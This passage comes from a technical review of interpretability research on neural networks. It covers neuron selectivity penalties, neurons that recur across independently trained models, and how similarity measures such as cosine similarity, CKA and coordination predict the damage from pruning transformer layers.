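Ranadive and colleagues then ablated units cumulatively within each module at different epochs, either starting with the most selective or in random order. In modules 4 and 6, removing selective units did more damage in early epochs than in later ones, while the effect of random removal stayed about the same. The trend was less clear in module 5. In all three modules, random removal did more damage than removing selective units at every epoch, so selective units were less important than typical units even early in training. Module 7 was the only one where removing selective units did more damage than random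 removal, and this was true throughout training.

The ablations only test what the network uses at each point. Ranadive and colleagues tested whether it needs selectivity to learn by applying the penalty (α = −20) to modules 4 to 6 at different times.

| When the penalty applied | Result |
|---|---|
| From the start, never switched off | Clearly lower accuracy, with no recovery by epoch 60 |
| From epoch 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 onwards | Close to ordinary training |
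| First four epochs only | Lower accuracy at first, recovered by about epoch 20 |

A network that trained for one epoch without the penalty could tolerate it from then on. Ranadive and colleagues conclude that the early rise in selectivity is critical to successful training. The recovery in the last row suggests a weaker conclusion, because missing the rise at the usual time delayed learning but did no lasting harm once the penalty was removed. The network apparently needs some period of learning without the penalty, but that period doesn't have to be the first epoch.

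They also suggest why selectivity rises so early. At that stage, the CKA between module 4 and the later layers was high, and it fell during training. They take this as a sign that the network starts out nearly linear, so that late layers can pass on crude class-specific signals from early ones as a shortcut. This is speculative, because the connections that add each block's input to its output could keep early and late layers similar even if the blocks were far from linear.

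The strength of the penalty matters when comparing this result with the earlier experiments. At α = −1, Ranadive and colleagues found little difference between ordinary training and training with a penalty from the start, and ResNet18 had even improved on Tiny ImageNet at that strength. At α = −20, a mean selectivity of 0.3 adds 6 to the loss. Guessing at random among 1,000 classes gives a cross-entropy of 6.9, so the penalty is nearly as large as the classification loss of an untrained network. An equally strong penalty on something else might also disrupt the first epoch. The penalised network showed signs of wider disruption, predicting a handful of classes far too often for the first few epochs. Encouraging selectivity had the same side effect and also lowered accuracy.

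Batch size raises a further doubt about what the penalty suppressed. Leavitt and Morcos computed the index separately on each training batch, which held about 20 or more images per class. Ranadive and colleagues used batches of 256 images for 1,000 classes, so a typical batch contained about 226 classes, most of them represented by one image. If they also computed the index on each batch, the highest class average was usually the response to a single image, and the penalty discouraged units from responding strongly to any particular image, whatever its class.

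Suppressing an early peak in modules 4 and 5 can't explain the results in two smaller networks, ResNet18 and ResNet34, because those modules had no such peak. Selectivity rose early only in modules 6 and 7, yet penalising it from the start still lowered accuracy more than penalising it from epoch 5. The extra loss may come from penalising module 6, or from the penalty's effect on an untrained network in general. Penalising one module at a time would help to distinguish these possibilities.

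## Neurons that recur across independently trained models

The training penalties changed what a single network learned. Researchers can also train several networks separately and look for neurons that appear in all of them to find out which neurons a task requires. Li and colleagues compared image classifiers this way in 2015, and researchers have since extended the comparison to language models with 30 billion parameters (the weights and biases that training adjusts). Similarity between networks bears on importance differently from similarity within a layer, because a matching neuron in another network can't replace one that is ablated.

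### How researchers match neurons

A neuron's position in its layer has no meaning, because swapping two neurons along with all their weights leaves the network's output unchanged. To compare two networks, researchers therefore run both on the same inputs and compute the Pearson correlation between each neuron in one and each neuron in the other. Suppose network A has neurons a1 and a2, network B has b1 and b2, and the correlations are as follows.

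| | b1 | b2 |
|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| a2 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

Both a1 and a2 have b1 as their best match, so taking each neuron's best match would count b1 twice. The mutual nearest neighbours rule keeps a pair only if each neuron is the other's best match, so it keeps a1 with b1 and drops a2 and b2. The rule sets no minimum correlation, so the pair with the highest correlation in the table always passes, however low that correlation is. The rule can also drop a neuron that has a good match. If a2 is a near-copy of a1, it is still dropped because a1 matches b1 slightly better.

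Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, set a threshold instead. They took five versions of GPT2-medium with the same architecture and training data but different random starting weights, and ran them on 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words). For each neuron in one version, they found the highest correlation with any neuron in each of the other four. The highest of tens of thousands of correlations will be above zero by chance, so they subtracted a baseline:

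excess correlation = average over the other models of (best correlation with a neuron − best correlation with a random mixture)

They made the random mixtures by multiplying each layer's activities by a random matrix, which roughly rotates the layer. A neuron with a best match of 0.8 and a baseline of 0.2 has an excess of 0.6. If single neurons had no special role, a neuron would match the mixtures about as well as it matches real neurons, and its excess would be near zero.

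Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron universal if its excess is above 0.5, and accept that no principle dictates that value.

| Model | Neurons | Universal |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2-small | 36,864 | 4.16% |
| GPT2-medium | 98,304 | 1.23% |
| Pythia-160M | 36,864 | 1.26% |

They also report a count of 1,253 for GPT2-medium, which works out at 1.27 per cent. They suggest that the share may fall as models grow, but their figures support this only weakly, because Pythia-160M has as many neurons as GPT2-small and less than a third of its share.

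The matches were consistent across the four comparison models. On average, a neuron's best correlation was only 0.049 higher in the model with the closest match than in the model with the poorest. Matching neurons also tended to lie at similar depths.

### What the universal neurons respond to

Many universal neurons have an obvious trigger. The most common type is active for one particular word or part of a word. For 18 of the 26 letters of the alphabet, GPT2-medium has a universal neuron that responds to the letter itself and, less strongly, to tokens that begin with it. Other universal neurons respond to a comma in the previous token, to certain positions in the text, to grammatical features such as negation, or to subjects such as places in Canada.

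Gurnee and colleagues also compared universal neurons with others in the same layer, which avoids the problems that pooling layers caused in image classifiers. Universal neurons are inactive more of the time but occasionally respond very strongly. The other neurons' weighted sums are close to normally distributed, without the rare extremes. We would expect rare, strong activity from a neuron that responds to a single uncommon feature, so this is evidence that neurons that are similar across networks also tend to be selective.

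Using Pearson correlation may exaggerate the link. Suppose two neurons have unrelated noise with a standard deviation of 1 on every input, and both add 10 on the same 1 per cent of inputs. Their correlation is about 0.5, although their activations are unrelated on the other 99 per cent. Neurons without such peaks have to agree over a much wider range of inputs to score as high. Subtracting the baseline doesn't remove this advantage, because the baseline uses a random mixture of neurons, which dilutes the peaks. Repeating the matching with a rank correlation would reduce the effect of the peaks.

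### Matches in larger models

*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) matches neurons that are mutual nearest neighbours and calls them Rosetta neurons, a term from a 2023 study of image models. Dravid and colleagues matched neurons across model families, which is a harder test than matching models that differ only in their starting weights. The language models came from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 families and were run on about 10 million tokens. Because these families split text into tokens differently, the researchers averaged each neuron's activity over stretches of text that start and end at token boundaries in both models. In vision, they matched image generators with models that analyse images, using 50,000 generated pictures. The vision models had up to about 5 billion parameters.

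For each pair of families, they counted the matches at several sizes and fitted a power law:

number of Rosetta neurons = c · xᵅ

Here x is the average number of neurons in the two models. The exponent α was between about 0.5 and 0.7 in both language and vision, so doubling the number of neurons multiplies the number of Rosetta neurons by 1.4 to 1.6. Across the language models, x ranges from about 40,000 to 2 million. Over that range, the number of Rosetta neurons grows by a factor of 7 to 15, while their share of all neurons falls to between a third and a seventh of its starting value.

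The fits have an R² (the share of variance explained) of around 0.99, but each curve has only three to six points, and a line through three steadily rising points will often fit that well. The vision curves with five points also switch to different families of image generator at the larger sizes, so size is not the only thing that changes. The similarity of the exponents across so many combinations of models is stronger evidence than the quality of the fits.

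Two controls test whether the matching procedure itself produces the trend. Untrained networks gave few matches, and the number did not grow systematically with size. When Dravid and colleagues shuffled one trained model's activities so they no longer lined up with the same inputs, only about 20 to 100 matches remained, again without a trend. The growth in matches therefore depends on what the networks learned.

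These controls don't explain why the share falls. Larger models might contain more near-copies of the same neuron, and the mutual-nearest-neighbour rule would drop many of them. Dravid and colleagues partly address this by counting two neurons as a match if each is among the other's k nearest neighbours. They found more pairs, but the exponents stayed in a narrow range below 1.

One family of image models, DINOv3, shows no clear power law. Unlike its predecessor, DINOv3 is trained to keep some statistics of its intermediate layers close to their values from earlier in training. Dravid and colleagues suspect that this changes how features are distributed over neurons. If they are right, the trend depends on the training method as well as on size.

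### The gap in selectivity

Dravid and colleagues scored selectivity differently for language and vision, and neither score is the class selectivity index. For language models, they used the weights through which a neuron affects the output. They computed the cosine similarity between these output weights and the vector that the model uses to score each possible next token, then took the excess kurtosis of the similarities over the whole vocabulary:

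excess kurtosis = average of ((similarity − mean) / standard deviation)⁴ − 3

The result is 0 for a normal distribution and large if a few tokens stand out. The score is about 95 if a neuron's output weights have one similarity with 1 token in 100 and another with the rest, and −2 if the tokens divide evenly between the two values. The score therefore measures how few tokens a neuron promotes or suppresses, rather than how few inputs activate it. A neuron that detects French text but promotes no particular word would get a low score.

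For vision models, the researchers showed the language model GPT-5.4 the 20 images that most activated a neuron, with maps of where in each image it was active, and asked whether a single visual feature explained all the activations. They did this for five sets of 100 Rosetta neurons and five sets of 100 other neurons at each size. To check GPT-5.4's reliability, they asked it to predict which of ten new images would activate a neuron, where half of them did. It was right 79 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Like the precision score for AlexNet units, this method uses only a neuron's strongest responses.

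The gap between Rosetta neurons and the others widened with model size on both measures. In Pythia, OPT and Qwen2.5, the average kurtosis of Rosetta neurons rose, while that of the others stayed near zero. In the vision models, the share of neurons judged to respond to a single feature rose among Rosetta neurons and fell among the rest. Dravid and colleagues call this the Neuron Polarization Effect.

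Part of the rise may come from the shrinking share of Rosetta neurons. Suppose that selectivity is spread evenly from 0 to 1 in every model, and that the most selective neurons match. If 20 per cent of neurons match in a small model, their average selectivity is 0.9. If 5 per cent match in a large one, the average is 0.975, although the distribution is the same. Comparing an equal share of the best-matched neurons at every size would test for this. A shrinking share can't explain why the other neurons in the vision models became less selective, because it would raise their average too, from 0.4 to 0.475 in this example.

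The kurtosis averages also pool neurons from all layers. Gurnee and colleagues found that neurons with a high score of this kind become more common after about the middle of GPT2-medium, so a difference in depth between the two groups would affect the comparison. Rosetta neurons occur throughout the models, and their distribution across layers is not the same for every model size. Universal neurons stand out from other neurons in the same layer, which makes it less likely that depth explains the whole gap.

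Dravid and colleagues also tested selectivity on a full dataset instead of a neuron's strongest responses. They took a Rosetta neuron and another neuron from the same layer of Pythia-6.9B, both most active on text labelled as JavaScript. For each neuron, they ranked functions from a collection in six programming languages by the neuron's average activity, then kept the highest-ranked functions until they had as much text as the collection's JavaScript portion.

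| Selection | F1 score for finding JavaScript | Perplexity after further training |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.06 | 3.59 |
| Other JavaScript neuron | 0.09 | 3.23 |
| Rosetta neuron | 0.98 | 3.02 |
| True labels | 1.00 | 3.01 |

The F1 score combines precision with the share of JavaScript found. Since the amounts of text were equal, a score of 0.98 means that about 98 per cent of the selection was JavaScript and it contained about 98 per cent of all the JavaScript. Perplexity, which is lower for better predictions, measures how well GPT-2 predicted new JavaScript after training on each selection. The Rosetta neuron is a far better detector than any unit Gale and colleagues found in AlexNet. But this comparison covers two hand-picked neurons, so it doesn't show how common such detectors are.

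### Superposition and a model of limited capacity

According to the superposition hypothesis, a network can represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons, so that a single neuron contributes to several features. This works if the features are sparse, meaning that each is present on few inputs, because features that share neurons then rarely interfere with each other. A neuron that responds to several unrelated features is called polysemantic, and one that responds to a single feature is called monosemantic.

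*Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (Longon, Klindt and Khosla, 2025) shows how superposition lowers the correlation between neurons even when two networks represent the same features. Suppose the features are uncorrelated and equally variable. If a neuron in one network responds only to feature 1, and a neuron in the other responds equally to features 1, 2 and 3, their correlation is 1/√3, or about 0.58. If the second neuron responds equally to n features, including feature 1, the correlation is 1/√n. If each neuron in one network responds equally to a pair of features, (1, 2), (3, 4) and so on, and the pairs in the other network are (2, 3), (4, 5) and so on, no neuron in one network has a correlation above 0.5 with any neuron in the other.

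Longon and colleagues confirmed in small trained networks that different starting weights lead to different groupings of the same features. They then replaced the neurons with features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild the activities from a few active components. When the networks had 64 features to represent, the match between two networks improved sharply for those with 16 or 32 neurons but got worse for those with 8. In two image classifiers trained on ImageNet, ResNet50 and a vision transformer, the match improved in a deep layer of both. In an intermediate layer, it improved in the vision transformer but got worse in ResNet50. A neuron without a match may therefore still carry a feature that other networks have learned, though the researchers accept that the autoencoder could also be creating new representations.

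Dravid and colleagues built a model of the trade-off. They rank features from most to least important and assume that importance falls as a power of the rank, wᵣ ∝ r^(−β), with β above 1. Importance here means how much a clean reading of the feature would reduce the loss. For each feature, they take the neuron that isolates it best, and define its isolation sᵣ as the variance due to the feature divided by the variance due to everything else. With N neurons, the network chooses the isolation of each feature to

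maximise Σ wᵣ log(1 + sᵣ), subject to Σ sᵣ ≤ κN

where κ is a constant. The logarithm means that cleaning up a badly mixed feature is worth more than purifying one that is already clean. At the best allocation, one more unit of isolation has the same value for every feature that gets any, so wᵣ / (1 + sᵣ) must be constant across those features. This gives

sᵣ = (r₀ / r)^β − 1 for r below r₀, and 0 beyond it

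The budget determines the cutoff r₀, which grows roughly as N^(1/β). Suppose that a feature needs an isolation of at least 3 for its neuron to match across networks. Two neurons that each isolate the same feature to degree s have a correlation of s / (1 + s), so an isolation of 3 gives a correlation of 0.75. If β = 2, having about four times as many neurons doubles the cutoff, in this example from 100 to 200.

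| Rank of feature | Isolation in the smaller network | Isolation in the larger network |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99 | 399 |
| 50 | 3 | 15 |
| 100 | 0 | 3 |
| 150 | 0 | 0.8 |

The smaller network has 50 matchable features and the larger one 100, so their number doubles while their share of neurons halves. In the larger network, features that were already clean become cleaner, but many more features remain mixed, because the model assumes that the number of features grows at least as fast as the number of neurons. This produces both the power law, with α = 1/β, and the widening gap in selectivity.

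The agreement on the exponent only weakly supports the model, because Dravid and colleagues don't measure β independently. Any exponent below 1 would fit some value of β (exponents of 0.5 to 0.7 correspond to β values of 2 to 1.4). The widening gap is a better test, because they derived its direction from the model. Their simulations recovered both trends, but the researchers built the predicted isolation into the artificial neurons, so this confirms the matching procedure but not the account of how networks learn.

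The model includes the assumption that Rosetta neurons carry the most important features. Dravid and colleagues did not ablate any neurons to test this.

### Removing the matched neurons

In *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018) reasoned that separately trained models learn similar properties, so neurons that recur across models are probably the important ones. They ranked the neurons in translation models by their correlation with neurons in other models, which required no labels, unlike the class selectivity index. By erasing neurons, they found that translation quality depended on the ones they had identified, many of which captured common linguistic phenomena. They could also change a translation in predictable ways by altering the activity of single neurons.

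Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, ran a similar test on five versions of GPT-2 small at three points in training, computing excess correlations over 5 million tokens. They compared one version with each of the other four separately, instead of averaging over the four as Gurnee and colleagues did. The counts below are based on the 36,864 neurons in each model.

| Training steps | Universal | Universal neurons | Other neurons |
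|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 4.74% | about 1,750 | about 35,100 |
| 200,000 | 5.56% | about 2,050 | about 34,800 |
| 300,000 | 5.71% | about 2,100 | about 34,800 |

The share of neurons that count as universal depends heavily on the threshold. At 300,000 steps, it is 11.33 per cent with a threshold of 0.4 and 2.41 per cent with a threshold of 0.6. The set of universal neurons is more stable over time, since over 80 per cent of those that were universal at one point in training were still universal at the next.

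Nandan and colleagues then set groups of neurons to zero. At all three points in training, removing the universal neurons substantially raised both the loss and the KL divergence between the model's original and altered predictions. Removing non-universal neurons changed both very little. They plot the changes but don't state their size in the text. The difference between the groups held at all three thresholds.

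This is the most direct evidence that neurons with counterparts in other networks matter more, but the comparison has gaps. Nandan and colleagues write that they removed all the non-universal neurons, which would be about 95 per cent of the total. It would be surprising if GPT-2 small predicted text almost as well without them. They also call these neurons controls, so they may have removed only a sample. The size of the control group could explain why removing it did less damage if it was much smaller than the universal group, but not if it was at least as large.

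Depth explains less of the result, because removing universal neurons still did more damage when Nandan and colleagues repeated the ablations one layer at a time. The effect was by far the largest in the first layer, possibly because many universal neurons in the first two layers identify the current token, information that every later layer can use.

They describe no control for the neurons' activity or the size of their weights. Gurnee and colleagues found that universal neurons typically have larger weights than others in the same layer, so removing them would tend to change the network more even if recurrence had nothing to do with importance. A fairer control would pair each universal neuron with a non-universal one from the same layer that has similar weights and range of activity.

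Zero ablation is a less likely explanation for the observed difference. Universal neurons usually have an output close to zero because they are inactive, so setting them to zero leaves them close to their usual state. The other neurons are active more often, so zeroing them should, if anything, cause more of the spoofing that Li and Janson describe, which would reduce the difference.

A few neurons could also account for much of the damage. Gurnee and colleagues report that GPT2-medium has 105 neurons that respond to the marker at the start of a text. Its attention heads, the components that move information between positions, often attend only to that marker when they have no information to add. If GPT-2 small has similar neurons, removing them might disrupt heads throughout the model. Ablating each family of universal neurons separately would test this.

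### A match elsewhere and a match in the same layer

If a neuron closely matches one in an independently trained network, this suggests that it is important, because both networks learned the same feature. A close match within the same layer suggests low importance instead, since the matching neuron could replace it, which is the reasoning behind Representative Substitution. Researchers may nevertheless compute both kinds of similarity with the same Pearson correlation.

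A neuron can have matches both in other models and within its own. Gurnee and colleagues were surprised by how many universal neurons had near-duplicates in the same model, including several for some letters of the alphabet. Judging by their weights, few were exact copies. The duplicates may agree on a common feature but differ on rarer ones, or each may detect the feature with some independent error, so that several together are more accurate than one. In either case, losing one neuron would make the network perform worse, but probably not by much.

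| | No close match in the same layer | Close match in the same layer |
|---|---|---|
| **Match in other networks** | Important on its own | Little damage alone, more if its duplicates go too |
| **No match in other networks** | Uncertain: may carry several features in superposition | Probably dispensable |

If neurons that are similar to those in other networks also tend to be similar to others in their own layer, each similarity can hide the other's relation to importance. Suppose both similarities have the same variance, their correlation with each other is 0.6, and importance is exactly similarity to other networks minus similarity within the layer. Importance then has a correlation of only 0.45 with similarity to other networks and −0.45 with similarity within the layer. Each similarity alone accounts for 20 per cent of the variance in importance, but together they account for all of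 it. Real neurons won't follow this rule exactly, and none of these studies measured both similarities on the same neurons and ablated each neuron alone, which would show how much the combination adds.

The matching rule affects such a test. A correlation threshold counts every neuron in a group of duplicates as universal, while mutual nearest-neighbour matching may keep only one. Ablating Rosetta neurons could therefore leave their duplicates in place and do little damage. Nandan and colleagues used a threshold and removed all the universal neurons at once, which would have removed many of the duplicates too. The damage from removing each universal neuron on its own might add up to much less, even if the features these neurons carry are essential.

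## Similar layers and removable layers

Comparing neurons across models first requires matching them, but the layers of one transformer are easy to compare because they all read from and write to the same running total. At each token, that total is a list of numbers, the state h. A layer computes an update g(h) and adds it:

new state = h + g(h)

Removing the layer means leaving out its update, so the next layer receives h unchanged. This is zero ablation applied to a whole layer.

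If a layer's update is small, the states before and after the layer are nearly the same, so removing it would seem to have little effect on later layers. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) set out this argument in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*. The final state is the initial state plus the sum of all the updates, so dropping one small term from a long sum changes little directly. However, every later layer then computes its update from a slightly different input, and these changes can accumulate. Gromov and colleagues therefore treated the argument as a hypothesis. They also expected deep layers to be easier to remove than shallow ones, because fewer layers come after them.

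### Pruning by similarity

Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, turned the argument into a score called Block Influence:

Block Influence = 1 − average cosine similarity between a layer's input and output states

A layer's score is one minus the cosine of the angle between the states before and after it (their cosine similarity), so a layer that barely changes the direction of the state scores close to 0. Men and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring layers. When they removed 10 of the 40 layers in the 13-billion-parameter model Llama-2-13B, its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, fell only from 55.0 to 52.2 per cent (their results table gives 54.7 after removal).

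Performance fell more on other tasks. Removing layers that made up about 27 per cent of the smaller Llama-2-7B lowered its MMLU score from 45.4 to 44.0, but lowered its score for summarising news articles from 19.4 to 0.7.

A common measure of damage that doesn't depend on choosing a task is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts ordinary text. If p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, then

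perplexity = exp(average of −ln p)

A model that always gives the right token a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20. Removing the last layer of Llama-2-7B raised perplexity from 7.60 to 13.37, although Men and colleagues had suggested, based on a mathematical argument, that deeper layers are more redundant. Nearly all of the increase came from removing the layer's feed-forward part, which they think works as part of the final readout.

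Gromov and colleagues removed blocks of consecutive layers, choosing the block with the smallest angle between its input and output states. They then "healed" the model with a little further training. MMLU accuracy stayed almost flat until they had removed about half the layers of the Llama-2 models, 35 per cent of Mistral-7B or 20 per cent of the Qwen models, and then dropped to chance. Performance on mathematical word problems fell as soon as they removed any layers.

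Removing the deepest layers except the last, regardless of similarity, worked nearly as well after healing. Choosing layers by similarity may therefore work largely because it selects deep layers. Trends with depth similarly influenced the correlations for single units.

Healing, or retraining a model after removing layers, makes it harder to compare criteria for choosing which layers to remove. In *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026) found that after healing, even a model with a quarter of its layers removed at random performed competitively. To test similarity as a measure of importance, researchers therefore have to evaluate the model before any retraining.

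### Cosine similarity and measured damage

Hinostroza and colleagues removed layers one at a time from three language models and measured the change in accuracy on ten datasets. They left out the first two and last two layers, which are obviously important. For the other 28 layers, the correlation between 1 minus cosine similarity and the change in accuracy was −0.46 in Pythia, −0.23 in Mistral and −0.15 in OLMo. The correlations are negative, as expected, because removing layers that changed the state more tended to reduce accuracy more. Leaving out the first and last layers probably lowers the correlations, but anyone pruning a model has to choose among the other 28.

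They also report that cosine similarity gave a layer the wrong rank in 93.8 per cent of cases. This is a strict standard, because it counts any departure from the exact rank among 28 as an error, and random ranking would be wrong 96.4 per cent of the time. By their looser standard, which ignores small errors, the ranking was still wrong in 53.6 per cent of cases.

Layer 16 of OLMo barely changes the state, yet removing it lowered accuracy by 66 per cent on average. Hinostroza and colleagues attribute this to a snowball effect, in which later layers amplify a small change. They also proved that, for any dataset of distinct inputs, one can construct a transformer that gets every input right but gets every input wrong when its lowest-scoring layer is removed, however low that layer's score is.

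Removing a layer can have a large effect even when its input and output are similar, because later layers can amplify the difference. If the later layers magnify any difference between states by at most a factor K, removing an update of length ε changes the final state by at most Kε. Similarity gives information about ε but not K. For example, suppose a layer moves the state from (1, 0) to (1, 0.01). The cosine similarity between the two states is 0.99995, but if a later layer multiplies the second number by 1,000, the update becomes the largest part of the state.

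The damage from removing a layer also depends on the task. Removing OLMo's layer 14 reduced accuracy by about 41 per cent on a set of mathematics problems and by about 1 per cent on a set of programming problems, yet the cosine similarity scores looked much the same on every dataset.

Cosine similarity can still be a better guide to pruning than an importance score that measures the wrong kind of damage. Hinostroza and colleagues removed a quarter of LLaMA3-8B without retraining it afterwards, choosing the layers separately for each of eight tasks. Average accuracy fell from 70.0 to 67.5 per cent when they chose layers by measured accuracy, to 59.5 when they chose by cosine similarity, and to 54.9 when they chose by perplexity.

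Cosine similarity also ignores the length of the update, so a layer could double the state and still score 0. In *SimDiff*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combined it with the size of the update, measured as an average squared or absolute change. When they removed eight layers from LLaMA3.1-8B, average accuracy fell from 62.8 per cent to 36.8 if the layers were chosen by cosine similarity alone and to 49.0 if they were chosen by the combined score. With six layers removed, the two methods were almost equal, at 52.8 and 53.0. On Mistral-7B with twelve layers removed, perplexity was 1,833 for cosine similarity, 1,131 for the combination with squared changes and 48 for the combination with absolute changes.

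Combining the measures helped in most of these tests, but the comparison gave the combined score an advantage. Chen, Zhang and colleagues chose how much weight to give each measure by pruning the model with different weightings and keeping the one that gave the lowest perplexity. The combined score therefore used measurements of the damage caused by pruning, which cosine similarity alone did not.

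### Computation that layers produce only together

Layers can also depend on each other, and similarity between states doesn't measure this directly. Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, isolate the dependence by running a model's layers in every combination. For layers i and j, with i first, they compute

U = (state with both) − (state with i only) − (state with j only) + (state with neither)

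The remaining term, g_j(h + g_i(h)) − g_j(h), is the change that layer i's update makes to layer j's update. Kim and Lim call it the connected component.

Suppose the state is a single number, 1. Layer i adds twice the current state, and layer j adds half of it. The state is 3 with i only, 1.5 with j only and 4.5 with both, so U = 4.5 − 3 − 1.5 + 1 = 1. If layer j added 0.5 whatever its input, the state with both would be 3.5 and U would be 0. U has the same form as the excess damage from ablating two units together, but it uses the state instead of the loss.

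For three layers, Kim and Lim start with the state after all three, subtract the three states with only two of the layers, add the three states with only one, and subtract the original state. This cancels the effects of single layers and pairs. Larger groups follow the same pattern, and a group of k layers requires 2ᵏ runs. To compare layers with updates of different sizes, they divide the length of U by the length of the last layer's actual update. In the example this gives 1/1.5, or 0.67. They call the result coordination, although it isn't a share of the update and can exceed 1.

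They measured coordination in five Pythia models, OLMo-1B and Amber-7B, whose developers all released copies saved during training. For adjacent pairs of layers, it rose from 0.30–0.43 in the earliest copies to 0.52–0.80 at the end of training. For groups of six, it rose from at most 0.07 to 0.37–1.40. Trained layers therefore depend on each other far more than layers with random weights do.

To test whether the connected component matters to the output, Kim and Lim subtracted it from the state and let the remaining layers run. In every model and for every group size from two to six, this raised perplexity more than subtracting a random vector of the same length. For groups of three in Pythia-6.9B, perplexity rose by a factor of 809, compared with 2 for the random vector. For groups of four in Amber-7B, the factors were 1.1 and 1.04. A random vector is a lenient control, because most directions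 in a space of thousands of dimensions may hardly affect the output. A vector drawn from the layer's usual updates would be a stricter control.

### CKA, coordination and the cost of removal

CKA, which compares the responses of two whole layers, is another common basis for pruning. *The Structural Scalpel* (2025), for example, treats a region of deep layers with high CKA as redundant. Kim and Lim found that pairs of layers with higher CKA had lower coordination in all seven models, with Spearman correlations from −0.66 to −0.19. CKA and coordination may both depend on how far apart the layers are, so correlations among pairs the same distance apart would be more informative.

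They then removed blocks of two, three or four consecutive layers, without retraining, and measured perplexity on text from Wikipedia. If layers with high CKA or low coordination are dispensable, removing the block with the highest CKA or the lowest coordination should raise perplexity only a little. The table gives the results for blocks of two layers.

| Model | Correlation of CKA with coordination | Intact perplexity | Lowest coordination removed | Highest CKA removed | Lowest CKA removed |
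|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | −0.52 | 34.7 | 70.2 | 68.2 | 139.4 |
| Pythia-1B | −0.66 | 30.4 | 233.1 | 76.3 | 233.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | −0.39 | 26.1 | 50.1 | 50.8 | 216.0 |
| Pythia-2.8B | −0.54 | 22.0 | 38.4 | 36.4 | 141.7 |
| Pythia-6.9B | −0.19 | 19.3 | 35.8 | 32.4 | 178.5 |
| OLMo-1B | −0.48 | 24.4 | 49.3 | 88.9 | 901.9 |
| Amber-7B | −0.48 | 11.0 | 23.8 | 55.7 | 26.9 |

For all three block sizes, removing the block with the highest CKA did less damage than removing the one with the lowest in Pythia and OLMo, but more in Amber. Choosing blocks by low coordination also failed, most clearly in Pythia-1B, where the least coordinated pair of layers also had the lowest CKA, and removing it did three times as much damage as removing the pair with the highest CKA. Across all 21 combinations of model and block size, removing the block chosen for high CKA did less damage than removing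 the one chosen for low coordination in 14, more in 6 and the same amount in 1.

The next table covers every possible block, not just the extremes, and shows how well each measure's ranking agreed with perplexity after removal. The correlations are signed so that 1 means a perfect ranking and a negative value means the measure tended to rank blocks in reverse order.

| Layers removed | CKA, Pythia and OLMo | CKA, Amber | Coordination, Pythia and OLMo | Coordination, Amber |
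|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.54 to 0.81 | −0.18 | 0.05 to 0.63 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.53 to 0.70 | −0.01 | 0.40 to 0.83 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.44 to 0.71 | 0.07 | 0.58 to 0.94 | 0.32 |

CKA ranked blocks of two layers better than coordination did in five of the seven models, but it did so in only three models for blocks of three layers and in one for blocks of four. This decline would make sense if longer blocks contain more joint computation, which a comparison of states doesn't capture. But a model with 16 layers has only 15 blocks of two, and they overlap, so some of these differences may be noise. Kim and Lim did not combine the two measures, but a combination might help because the measures fail in different models.

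Depth may explain much of CKA's success here. In 13 of the 15 Pythia cases, the block with the lowest CKA was in the early layers, where removing layers badly hurts performance. A rule that protected the early layers and ignored CKA might have done nearly as well. In Amber, the blocks with the highest CKA were close to the output, and removing them badly hurt performance.

Removing the least damaging block in these comparisons, a pair of layers in Pythia-2.8B, still raised perplexity by 65 per cent. High similarity helped to identify the less damaging removals in six models, but none of those removals was harmless.

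Kim and Lim point out that low coordination has a similar limit, because a layer can contribute a lot independently of other layers. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025), for example, reports that in the second half of the models it studied, the layers' computations depended little on each other, yet nearly all the layers mattered for predicting the current token.

### One function, many hidden layers

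These experiments compare layers within one model. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) asked how far a network's function determines its hidden layer. They studied two-layer linear networks, which can be solved exactly. The hidden layer is W₁x and the output is W₂W₁x, where x is the input and W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ changes the hidden layer to QW₁x but leaves the output unchanged, because Q⁻¹ undoes Q.

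Take a network that copies its input, with both weight matrices equal to the identity, and choose (with a semicolon between rows)

Q = (1 1; 0 0.1) and Q⁻¹ = (1 −10; 0 10)

In the new network, W₁ is Q and W₂ is Q⁻¹.

| Input | Hidden layer, original | Hidden layer, new | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 0.1) | (0, 1) |

The two inputs are at right angles in the original hidden layer, but their cosine similarity in the new one is 0.995. If we add the inputs (−1, 0) and (0, −1), so that the average is zero, the CKA between the two hidden layers is 0.71, although the networks compute the same function. Conversely, if we keep the original hidden layer and make W₂ swap the two numbers, the CKA is 1 but every output is different.

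The new network pays for its unusual hidden layer with large output weights. It tells the two inputs apart by a difference of 0.1, which it has to multiply by 10, so small errors in the weights matter more. Braun and colleagues calculated the expected loss when random noise disturbs the weights. Noise in W₂ does damage in proportion to the squared hidden activities it multiplies, and W₂ in turn magnifies noise in W₁. With suitably scaled noise, the loss depends on

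‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖²

where X holds all the inputs as columns and the bars again stand for the Frobenius norm. For the four inputs in the example, the sum is 6 in the original network and 205 in the new one.

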